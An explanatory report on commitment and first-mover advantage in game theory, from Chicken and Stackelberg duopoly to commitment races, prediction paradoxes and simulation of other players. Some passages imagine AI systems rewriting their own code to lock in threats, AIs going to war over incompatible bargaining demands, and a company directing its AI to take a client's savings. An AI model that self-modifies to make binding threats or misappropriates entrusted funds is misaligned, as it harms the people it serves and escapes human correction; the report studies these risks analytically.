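# Does the first-mover value of commitment grow or shrink as agents become more capable?

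## What is the advantage of committing first, and how is it measured?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to yield and both lose badly if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers steer at each other down the middle of a road, and the one who swerves is the "chicken". Suppose that one driver, in plain view of the other, pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other driver swerves to avoid a certain crash.

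Game theorists call throwing out the wheel a commitment, which is a step that removes or penalises an agent's own later options so that the agent will act in a stated way. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The leader commits first, and the follower learns of the commitment and then chooses. Commitments also appear in wage talks, price-setting and nuclear deterrence, and more recently in work on how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another. Whether leading becomes more or less valuable as agents become more capable depends partly on what we compare the leader's payoff with.

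### Two gains

The table gives example payoffs for the drivers. The first number in each cell goes to the driver who picks the row, and the second goes to the driver who picks the column.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | −8, −8 |

If both drivers choose at the same moment, each wants to make a best response, which is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other does. A pair of choices that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has two obvious ones, in which one driver goes Straight and the other swerves. The payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other. In a third equilibrium, both drivers go Straight with the same probability p, set so that neither has a reason to prefer either choice. If the crash payoff is −c, the expected payoff against an opponent who goes Straight with probability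 p is 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, for swerving and 3(1 − p) − cp for going Straight. The two are equal when p = 1/(2 + c). With c = 8, each driver goes Straight one time in ten, they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of 1.9.

Now one of them throws out the wheel. The leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1. The gain from committing is the leader's payoff minus what it would get if both chose at the same time, or 3 − 1.9 = 1.1. The gain from being first rather than second is the leader's payoff minus the follower's, or 3 − 1 = 2. *Competing for market shares* (Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke, 2019) calls the first gain the "value of commitment" and the second the "first-mover advantage", though in ordinary talk people treat them as the same thing. The value of commitment matters to an agent whose opponent has no means of committing, while the first-mover advantage matters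 to an agent that is sure one of the two will commit and can affect only which.

The two gains also respond differently to the stakes. The gain from committing is 1 + 1/(2 + c), where c is the loss from a crash. If that loss were 98 instead of 8, the gain would fall from 1.1 to about 1.01, because drivers who fear the crash more already avoid it when they choose at the same time. The gain from being first rather than second would stay at 2.

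The 1.1 figure also depends on the choice of baseline. If local custom were already for the northbound driver to go Straight, that driver would get 3 without committing and gain nothing by committing, while the southbound driver would gain 2. The symmetric equilibrium is the natural baseline when nothing distinguishes the two agents, and this report uses it from here on.

### What a commitment needs

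The modern account of the tactic comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates it with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller won't believe a refusal to go higher, because the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now give the buyer a surplus of less than $4,000 before the forfeit, so the buyer would lose money by accepting it. Since the buyer would now refuse to go higher, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

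Three things have to hold for this to work. The commitment has to bind. Schelling points out that the seller could go to the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet, and if the third party agrees, the haggling is back where it started. How much depends on binding varies from game to game. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a case where everything does. In the game that Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses as an illustration, one player chooses Up or Down and the other Left or Right:

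| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up pays the row player one unit more than Down whatever the other does. The column player therefore expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player's best response is Right, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. Announcing Down without committing to it achieves nothing, because the column player can foresee that the row player would switch to Up and get 3. In Chicken, the leader has no reason to switch once the follower has swerved, because Straight is already the best response to Swerve. Removing the steering wheel matters only if the follower does not swerve.

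The follower also has to see the commitment. If a driver throws out the steering wheel in secret, the opponent still goes Straight one time in ten, so the driver expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.9, the same as before. A hidden commitment in Chicken therefore gives no advantage. Schelling considers it a needless surrender of flexibility, and much of his essay describes ways to make a commitment visible, such as having negotiators stake their reputation in public, or sending an agent with written instructions who cannot reach the board that wrote them.

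Committing first also helps only if the follower adapts. Schelling's seller might refuse to sell the house out of spite. An opponent may be unable to understand a threat, may lack the authority to give what the leader demands, or may already have committed to $19,000. In Chicken, a follower who fails to adapt changes the leader's payoff from 3 to −8, which is a large risk for a gain of 1.1.

When all three conditions hold, economists call the situation Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible commitment, then chooses the commitment whose response leaves the leader best off. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and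 each earns 16. If one firm commits first, it makes 6 units and the follower's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 to the follower's 9. The gain from committing, compared with choosing at the same time, is only 2, while the gain from being first rather than second is 9.

### When it is better to go second

Not every game favours the leader. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a penny from the other if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If they choose simultaneously, the game is worth 0 to both. A player who visibly and irrevocably commits to heads loses the penny, so both gains are negative.

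When firms compete on price, the two gains have opposite signs, because leading earns a firm more than choosing simultaneously but less than following. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) studies two firms that sell similar but not identical products. The leader sets a higher price than it would if both chose simultaneously, knowing that its rival will respond by raising its own price, though by less. The follower earns more than the leader because its lower price draws away some of the leader's customers. We can put numbers into the model by assuming that each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus 0.9 times its rival's price, at no cost. The follower then earns 1.099 and the leader 0.883, while each would earn 0.826 if they chose simultaneously.

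In 1985 the economist Esther Gal-Or gave a general rule for whether the leader or the follower earns more when two firms are identical. It depends on how a firm best responds when its rival does more. If the best response is to do less, as with output, the leader earns more. If the best response is to do more as well, as with prices, the follower earns more. Chicken is an example of the first case, because the best response to a rival who goes straight is to swerve.

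von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, adds a sharper result about the follower. In symmetric games with a single symmetric equilibrium, where each player's payoff also moves steadily in one direction along its own best responses, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both chose at once. It never lands in between. In these games, then, wherever there is a gain from being first rather than second, following is worse than having no leader at all. Chicken has too many equilibria for the theorem to cover it, but it shows the same pattern: the follower's 1 is below the 1.9.

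The two gains differ most in the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are equal, each player receives that number. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Because each wants to undercut the other by one, the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. If a leader commits to 100, the follower's best response is 99, so the leader receives 97 and the follower 101. The leader gets 95 more than in the equilibrium, but 4 less than the follower.

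| Game | Leader | Follower | Each, choosing at once | Gain from committing | Gain from being first rather than second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Output competition | 18 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Price competition | 0.883 | 1.099 | 0.826 | 0.057 | −0.216 |
| Traveler's Dilemma, committing to 100 | 97 | 101 | 2 | 95 | −4 |
| Matching pennies, committing to heads | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

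The negative entry for committing in matching pennies disappears if the leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which is a set of odds rather than a single choice. A leader who commits to tossing a fair coin gives the follower nothing to exploit and expects 0, as in simultaneous play. Conitzer stresses that the follower must see the odds but not the result of the toss, since a follower who sees the result can exploit it as if the leader had committed to heads or tails. In Conitzer's own game, a leader who commits to playing Down 51% of the time still induces the follower to play Right, and expects 2.49 instead of the 2 from always playing Down.

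This holds generally. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games a leader free to commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. The idea is easy to follow in Chicken. The leader could always commit to its equilibrium odds, going Straight one time in ten. That leaves the follower indifferent, and a hair more than one in ten makes swerving strictly better for the follower, which lifts the leader from 1.9 to about 2.1. From there the leader can keep raising the odds while the follower keeps swerving, all the way to certainty and a payoff of 3. (Some games contain ties that the leader cannot break in this way, and for those the theorem compares the range of the leader's possible payoffs with the range in simultaneous play.)

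Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) add in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that when the leader's best commitment is to a single choice, that choice and the follower's response already form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, again leaving such ties aside. So in Chicken, throwing out the wheel only settles which of the two lopsided equilibria the drivers end up in.

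The guarantee covers only the leader's gain from committing and does not rule out the follower doing even better. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The guarantee also applies only to behaviour that the follower can observe, a limit that Conitzer (2016) examines in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* for security patrols with hidden guards. Finally, it assumes that the follower reliably gives the best response, which people often do not.

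Hörtnagl and colleagues had 120 students in Innsbruck compete in pairs for a prize of 144, which was divided in proportion to what each player invested. In theory, each player invests 36 and earns 36 whatever the order of moves, so both gains are zero. In the laboratory, second movers earned considerably more than first movers. Many first movers invested less than 36, apparently hoping that the other player would hold back too, and the second movers took advantage of it. First movers who invested more than 36 earned as much as their partners or slightly more, but their absolute earnings were lower. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment by Weimann and colleagues, who had altered the contest so that theory favoured the first mover. Second movers still earned more, punishing high opening investments and exploiting low ones. Both results suggest that the textbook figures overstate the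 value of moving first against human followers, at least where followers can retaliate without losing much.

### Commitment races

When both agents want to lead, something has to determine which one does. Van Damme and Hurkens speak of a "Stackelberg war" between firms that compete on output. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo generalised the worry to agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents will make threats when the target seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats. Each therefore has reason to commit early, while it still knows little and before it learns what the others have committed to, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first. This situation is a commitment race. Kokotajlo held this view loosely and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

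An agent moves first, in the sense used here, when its choice is fixed independently of the other agent's and the other adapts to it. This may be called the subjective order, and it can differ from the order in time. Suppose one driver throws out the steering wheel at noon and the other, having heard nothing, does so at one o'clock. Neither adapted to the other, so there is no leader, and they crash. Now suppose a driver can tell today that the other will throw out the wheel tomorrow whatever happens, and arranges today to swerve. The driver who acts tomorrow is the leader, because the other adapted to that choice.

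A collision occurs when two parties make incompatible commitments without knowing of each other's, and both carry them out. Schelling described one in 1956. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the parties bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by post, and each letter is binding once signed, their letters can cross. Buyer and seller are then committed to different prices, and there is no sale. Schelling notes that a party known to be out of reach of the mail has an advantage, because no message can deter that party from committing.

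### Five abilities

That last observation is a reason not to assume that the more capable agent wins. Schelling denied that intelligence, skill in debate or wealth are universal advantages in bargaining, and thought they were often disadvantages. For example, a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. "More capable" also covers at least five abilities, which matter to different parts of the account above.

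A more capable agent may think faster, and so work out sooner that a commitment would benefit it. It may predict others better, which lets it respond to commitments they haven't made yet, for better or worse. It may also get better at binding itself. People are poor at this and need outside constraints such as bets, boards of directors and angry union members, whereas Kokotajlo expects that an advanced AI system could simply alter its own code. The agent may get better at verifying what others have bound themselves to, so that fewer real commitments go unseen and fewer bluffs succeed. Finally, it may be able to make its commitments conditional on those of others, for example by going Straight only if its opponent has not committed to swerve whenever the agent swerves. These abilities need not all move the two gains in the same direction, and one that raises the leader's payoff may also raise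 the chance of a collision.

It also matters whether everyone acquires an ability or only one side does. Schelling's imaginary culture illustrates this for the ability to bind oneself. If everyone treats "cross my heart" as binding, whoever says it first wins, and people bargaining by post risk a stalemate. If only the members of one sect treat it as binding, and everyone knows who belongs, members win against outsiders even when the outsider speaks first, because the outsider's stated price isn't binding. Similarly, in Chicken, a driver can count on a payoff of 3 if only their steering wheel is removable. If both drivers' wheels are removable, a driver may end up with 3, 1 or −8.

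## Does faster thinking make agents commit earlier?

An agent that thinks faster will notice sooner that it could gain by committing, so faster thinking should make agents commit earlier in clock time. Earlier timing alone has little effect on the value of commitment, but that value would change if faster thinkers also committed after less thought or made incompatible commitments more often.

### Why agents would commit too soon

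Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* depends on agents giving in to the credible threats they learn of. They give in because they consider only expected consequences, not how their options came about. Kokotajlo grants that reputation can lead even such an agent to refuse, as when paying one schoolyard bully would attract others. But when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, they outweigh reputation.

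Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what its rivals have done, but it can't easily think without also learning about them. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before it commits. Thinking longer would give it a better commitment, with sensible exceptions and a realistic demand. But the agent might also work out what a rival is going to do, and then it would give way.

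Kokotajlo compares the pressure to commit early to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to take most of a pot of money, which ends the game. Suppose the pot starts at 4 coins and doubles with each of the first three passes, and a player who takes gets three quarters of it and leaves the rest to the other. If the player with the fourth turn also passes, they split the 32 coins equally, but that player would rather take 24 coins than 16. The player with the third turn foresees this and takes 12 rather than be left with 8. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player takes 3 coins immediately and leaves 1, even though each would have received 16 if both had kept passing.

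In a commitment race, agents that wait gain knowledge rather than a larger pot, and hasty commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

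Even a small difference between the two definitions can make the agents' demands incompatible. Suppose one agent values a resource in proportion to its share, and the other by the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent 66.7%, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If the first agent insists on its Nash share and the second insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 38.2%, their claims add up to 104.9% of the resource.

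This argument does not depend on how fast agents think. Agents under this pressure would commit after only a few thoughts, whether those thoughts took seconds or years.

### Is there a deadline?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, responds to the claim that agents have to hurry to commit. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that are too far apart to exchange messages. They can bargain only by simulating each other and acting on what they find, which is known as acausal trade. An agent in that position doesn't learn of a rival's commitment until it runs the simulation, and it can delay the simulation for as long as it likes.

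According to the post, an agent faces only two deadlines. It has to commit before it reads the other agent's commitment, and before it has spent so much computing power on the decision that the other agent can no longer simulate it and read the result. Within those limits, a fast thinker could do centuries of human thinking and still be first in the subjective order. If this is right, faster thinking leads to better-considered commitments.

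Two agents that both commit without looking may still make incompatible demands, so the author adds a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty triggers a further one until both agents are left with 47%, so a two-point overlap destroys six points of the pie. The loss grows in proportion to the overlap, so the author is counting on superintelligences to guess each other's demands well. Under the same rule, two agents that each claimed 60% would end up with 20% each.

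A day after posting, the author was less sure of the scheme, which requires an agent to think hard about what to commit to without accidentally imagining its rival so accurately that the rival can influence it. The author gave this a 75% chance of working. Three days later the author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any rival that made an immovable demand before knowing about the exception. The exception cannot have encouraged such a rival, and yielding avoids a fight. But if agents reason like this, they benefit from making immovable demands early, before learning of such exceptions, so they again have reason to race to commit first.

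Kokotajlo has suggested something similar for AI systems. They could work out and adopt good bargaining principles before thinking in detail about what rivals are likely to commit to. A fast thinker would finish this step early. Kokotajlo concedes that plans of this kind have a weakness. While an agent is working out which exceptions its principles need, it may realise that some type of rival will threaten it regardless, and give in by making an exception for that type.

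Both proposals assume that an agent decides when to learn about its rival. But when agents share a road or a market, the rival can force the agent to learn of a commitment by making it in plain view, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel, unless the agent deliberately doesn't look.

Delay itself can also lower an agent's payoff. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, models players as programs that can read each other's code, and reduces each player's payoff slightly with every step its program takes. In one example, a player is guaranteed a payoff of 1 and can never get more, so it acts at once instead of reading the other's code. Fortnow suggests a discount of about one part in a trillion per step for the computers of the time, which would reduce a payoff of 3 to 1.1 after a trillion steps. If the discount reflects elapsed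 time, a machine ten times as fast would still get 2.7 after the same number of steps. Discounting therefore gives a faster agent less reason to cut its thinking short.

Sometimes the rules fix when an agent can commit. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, study bargaining between parties such as two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their routes. Until a deadline, each company uses its computer to look for better routes for itself, for the other company or for the two combined. Then one of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A faster computer finds better routes and gives a better idea of what the other side would accept, but it doesn't let a company make its offer before the deadline.

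### Thinking speed and verification delay

If an agent can't choose when it learns of a commitment, the risk of a collision depends on the verification delay, the time the other side needs to receive the commitment and check that it is real. Suppose two drivers each pick a random moment within a window of W hours to throw out the steering wheel, and do so unless they have already seen the other do it. Each sees the other's commitment after a delay of d hours. They collide if their chosen moments fall within d hours of each other, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − d/W)².

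Call this chance P. If they don't collide, one of them gets 3 and the other gets 1, so before the race each expects 2 on average. If they do collide, each gets −8. Each therefore expects 2(1 − P) − 8P, or 2 − 10P.

| Window | Verification delay | Chance of a collision | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 hour | 2% | 1.8 |
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 19% | 0.1 |
| 10 hours | 6 minutes | 2% | 1.8 |
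| 100 hours | 6 minutes | 0.2% | 1.98 |

If the agents decide ten times faster but verification takes as long as before, the chance of a collision rises from 2% to 19%. If verification also becomes ten times faster, the chance stays at 2%, because it depends on the ratio of the verification delay to the window in which the agents decide. The gain from being first rather than second is 2 in every row, because it compares a leader with a follower, and a collision produces neither.

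Drivers who cannot commit expect a payoff of 1.9 each, so drivers who race to commit do worse once the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. The chance stays below 1% only if the delay is less than about half a percent of the window.

Faster thinking is likely to shorten the window by more than it shortens the delay, because it speeds up only the thinking part of verification. An agent may read a rival's code more quickly, but the message still takes time to travel, and someone may have to check that the rival's hardware is running that code.

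The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes such a collision in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies). Two AIs want the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but the other needs time to verify that it has done so. If both commit before either can verify the other's commitment, their demands total 120% of the resource.

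An obvious remedy is for each AI to drop its demand if it finds that the other has already made an incompatible one. The Center points out that an AI might reject this remedy, because a rival that knew it would drop its demand could exploit this by demanding a lot.

### What happens when agents choose their moment

The drivers in the table commit at random moments, which real agents have no reason to do. With a 10-hour window and a one-hour delay, a driver who commits at the very start has a 10% chance of a crash and otherwise leads, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.9, compared with 0.1 when both commit at random. The other driver can work this out too, but if both commit at the start they crash, and either would have done better to wait and get the follower's payoff of 1.

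Economists call this problem pre-emption. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology. The cost of adopting falls over time, and the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. A firm without a rival would wait until the technology was cheap, but a firm with a rival wants to adopt just before the other does. This pushes the first adoption earlier, until the higher cost makes going first worth no more than going second, which the paper calls "rent equalization".

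We can treat thinking time in the same way, since a hasty commitment is worth less to the leader than a careful one. Suppose the leader gets −1 by committing without any thought, and each hour of thinking adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 3 after 40 hours. The follower always gets 1. An agent whose rival could not commit would think for the full 40 hours and get 3. If both can commit, and each sees the other's commitment almost immediately, one of them commits after 20 hours, when leading is worth only 1. Agents that think ten times faster do the same amount of thinking in two hours, so they commit then and still get 1.

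Fudenberg and Tirole treated time as continuous, and their argument relied on informally picturing it as a series of very short steps. Steg (2016) justified this picture in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proving that if two agents can act only at fixed steps and follow the same strategy, the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the steps get shorter.

Steg's formulas also apply to Chicken. Suppose that at each step both drivers can throw out the steering wheel, and that each sees before the next step whether the other has done so. If the other driver commits with probability p at each step, a driver who commits gets 3(1 − p) − 8p on average, or 3 − 11p. A driver who keeps waiting ends up as the follower and gets 1. The two are equal when p = 2/11, so each driver commits with that probability at every step until one does.

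*Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013) analyses a similar race between two investors, in which each leads with probability (1 − p)/(2 − p) and both move together with probability p/(2 − p). For the drivers, the chances are 45% for leading, 45% for following and 10% for a collision. Each driver's expected payoff is therefore 0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, the same as from letting the other lead and 0.9 less than if neither could commit.

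None of these figures depends on the length of a step, so if verification becomes faster, the drivers commit sooner and collide just as often. The last row of the table is therefore too optimistic, because it is based on agents continuing to spread their commitments over 100 hours even though a rival could commit first.

Faster thinking leaves agents worse off if they face a fixed outside deadline. Suppose that drivers who have not committed by the deadline choose simultaneously, with an expected payoff of 1.9 each. If they have one chance to commit beforehand, each driver's expected payoff at the outset is 1.80. It falls to 1.20 with ten chances and 1.03 with twenty. Agents that think and verify faster have more chances to commit before the deadline, so they lose more of the 1.9.

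How fast agents think relative to the verification delay still matters when thinking improves the commitment. In the example where a careful commitment takes 40 hours, suppose each agent has one chance to commit per verification delay, and the delay is an hour. Agents that think at the original speed collide about 4.5% of the time, and agents that think ten times faster collide about 9% of the time. If the delay also falls to six minutes, the collision rate returns to 4.5%.

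Fudenberg and Tirole found two limits to their result. Pre-emption equalises the payoffs when there are two firms, but not necessarily when there are more. And if there is little to gain from pre-empting, both firms can hold off and adopt late, which is better for them. Two agents might likewise hold off from committing if each expected a higher payoff from waiting until both knew more than from winning early. In Chicken, the winner gets 3, well above the 1.9 from choosing at the same time, so the drivers race.

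### Evidence from high-frequency trading

Financial markets give some evidence of what happens to the reward for being first when everyone gets faster. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices move together over longer periods but not from one millisecond to the next. When the futures price rises, a program can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

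According to a Richmond Fed summary of the study, these openings lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders were closing them about fourteen times faster, but the profit from getting there first stayed the same. The drivers' payoffs would lead us to expect this, since the gap between leader and follower stays at 2 however fast the race is.

Budish and colleagues blame the market's design, in which exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. Being a millisecond ahead would then usually gain a trader nothing.

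Trading is only partly comparable to commitment. A slower trader misses an opportunity but does not have to give way to the faster one. Two traders who go for the same opening also do not ruin each other, because the exchange fills one order before the other. The trading figures therefore support the claim that greater speed does not reduce the reward for being first, but they include nothing like the crashes that make racing so harmful in Chicken.

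## Does predicting the other agent protect against its commitments?

Prediction protects a driver from crashing, but not from having to give way to the other driver's commitment. A driver who foresees that the other has thrown out the steering wheel will swerve, which is what the other driver wanted. Anyone who is sure of facing a perfect predictor can therefore go Straight without fear, because the predictor will foresee it and swerve.

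### Losing to a worse predictor

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human plays against an AI agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows little about the agent except that it predicts very well. The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9 and the agent writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier, since the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.)

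If neither player could predict the other, the natural outcome would be $5 each, so the agent's foresight costs it $4 and earns the human $4. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

The human in this game takes no dramatic step to commit, such as throwing out a steering wheel. Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a smaller version of the game, disagreed about whether the human commits at all. One objected that writing a number is just making a move. Another replied that the human's reasoning works like a binding commitment, because it leaves the agent in no doubt about what the human will do. The human comes first in subjective order even if the agent writes its number first, because only the agent's number depends on the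 other player's.

Another reader pointed out that the human also predicts perfectly, since the human correctly foresaw the agent's 1. But the two players know different things. The human knows that the agent will make its best response to whatever the human writes, and can use this to choose among outcomes. The agent knows only that the human will write 9, so it can only respond to that.

The human can gain by asking for more even if the agent's predictions are imperfect. In the smaller game, each player in effect asks for $1 or $2, and both get nothing if both ask for $2. If the agent predicts correctly with probability p, asking for $2 earns the human $2p on average, while asking for $1 always earns $1, so the human does better by asking for $2 if the agent is right more than half the time. In the original game, suppose the agent writes 5 whenever it predicts wrongly. Writing 9 then earns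 the human 9p on average, which is more than the guaranteed 5 from writing 5 if p is above about 56%.

### When the player can simulate the predictor

An older puzzle, "agent simulates predictor", has a similar moral. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

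Now suppose the player has far more computing power than the predictor. The player can simulate the predictor and find out whether the closed box contains the $1 million. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more in either case, so the player takes both. The predictor can't run the player's whole computation, but it can predict this choice by general reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. The player gets $1,000, while a player too weak to run the simulation might have taken one box and left with $1 million.

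Such a powerful player could make the predictor wrong by simulating it and then doing the opposite of what it predicted, but the player would then have to leave with nothing whenever it found the closed box empty. The puzzle only requires the predictor to be right about players who take the extra $1,000 when they know what the box contains.

The kind of predictive advantage the player has also matters. In a formal version, the player and the predictor each search for mathematical proofs about the other. If the player has stronger axioms that let it prove the predictor's reasoning is sound, but can search only through short proofs, it takes one box and gets the million. If they swap abilities, the player takes both boxes and the closed one is empty. Better reasoning about others is therefore not always harmful. The harm comes from computing the other side's choice and then treating it as given.

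### Omniscience in Chicken

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams used game theory to study how an omniscient being would fare against an ordinary human. In Chicken, the omniscient being does worse than the human, a result Brams calls the paradox of omniscience. A human who knows that the opponent is omniscient goes Straight, and the opponent foresees this and swerves. With the payoffs used here, the human gets 3 and the omniscient driver gets 1.

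Omniscience hurts a driver only if the human knows about it. Suppose the omniscient driver keeps it secret, so the human goes Straight one time in ten as usual. The omniscient driver swerves those times and goes Straight the rest, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. It would average 1.9 without foresight, and it gets 1 when the human knows about its foresight. Perfect prediction therefore raises the driver's payoff by 0.9 if it can be hidden and lowers it by the same amount if it can't.

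Brams also checked how common the problem is among the 78 essentially different games in which two players have two options each and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes. Chicken and five others are vulnerable to the paradox. In two more, the human can hold the omniscient player below its best outcome but can't get their own best outcome either. Eight games is a small share, but the count gives every game equal weight, and Chicken is the standard model of two parties who each want the other to back down.

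Brams thought that the omniscient player could escape the paradox if the game continued after the first choices. In his theory of moves, those choices only set a starting position, from which the players can move and countermove. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees and argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Further moves would also be little help against a real commitment, since a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel can no longer turn.

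### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, turned these puzzles into a general model. They had AI agents in mind, because someone with an agent's source code may be able to run it and see what it will do. In their model, one player of an ordinary two-player game can also pay a cost c to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then make a best response.

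If c is high enough, the player never simulates and the game is unchanged. If c is negative, meaning that someone subsidises simulation, the player always simulates, because responding to a known choice is never worse than choosing blind and the subsidy makes it strictly better. The simulated player can work out that the other will predict its choice and best-respond to it, so it chooses as a Stackelberg leader would.

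Kovařík and colleagues give an example that they call the commitment game. The row player is the one who may be able to simulate.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player expects Left and plays Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. With subsidised simulation, the column player knows that Left would lead to Down and give it 1, while Right would lead to Up and give it 2. It plays Right, and the row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1, not counting the subsidy.

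The row player can still end up worse off when simulation is optional and lowers its payoff. The original equilibrium survives, because a row player who is already sure of Left has no reason to simulate. But the option creates other equilibria, including a bad one. Suppose simulating lowers the row player's payoff by 0.1. In the bad equilibrium, the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up without simulating, while the column player plays Right 95% of the time. The row player gets 0.95 and the column player gets 2. The row player would be better off if it could prove that it was unable to simulate.

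If simulation is free, the original equilibrium also becomes fragile. Suppose the column player occasionally plays Right by mistake. The row player then does slightly better by simulating than by playing Down without simulating, and once the row player simulates, the column player prefers to play Right.

### Games in which prediction helps

Simulation can benefit both players. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice could let a company's AI system manage her $100,000 in savings. If the company cooperates, it and Alice split a $50,000 profit equally. But the company could instead instruct its AI to take the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the company to steal the money, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

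Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to have the AI tested. In the new equilibrium, she tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts the company blindly, and the company steals with a probability of 7%. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Both Alice and the company would like the company to commit to being honest. Simulation achieves most of what that commitment would, because it lets Alice see the company's choice.

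Cheaper testing would not make Alice test more often, because how often she must test to make stealing unattractive depends on the company's payoffs, not on the price of the test. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still test five times in six, but the company would steal only 1% of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off, whatever it costs. Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins $1 if the numbers match and loses $1 if they don't. Without simulation, the simulator loses 80 cents on average. With free simulation, it wins every time. A player who would lose by committing openly, as in this game, also loses by being predictable.

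Prediction can also hurt both players. Suppose two founders can each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them will then lock their share behind a four-letter password. A partner who could simulate the choice of password would steal the money. The founder who would set the password foresees this and refuses to start the business.

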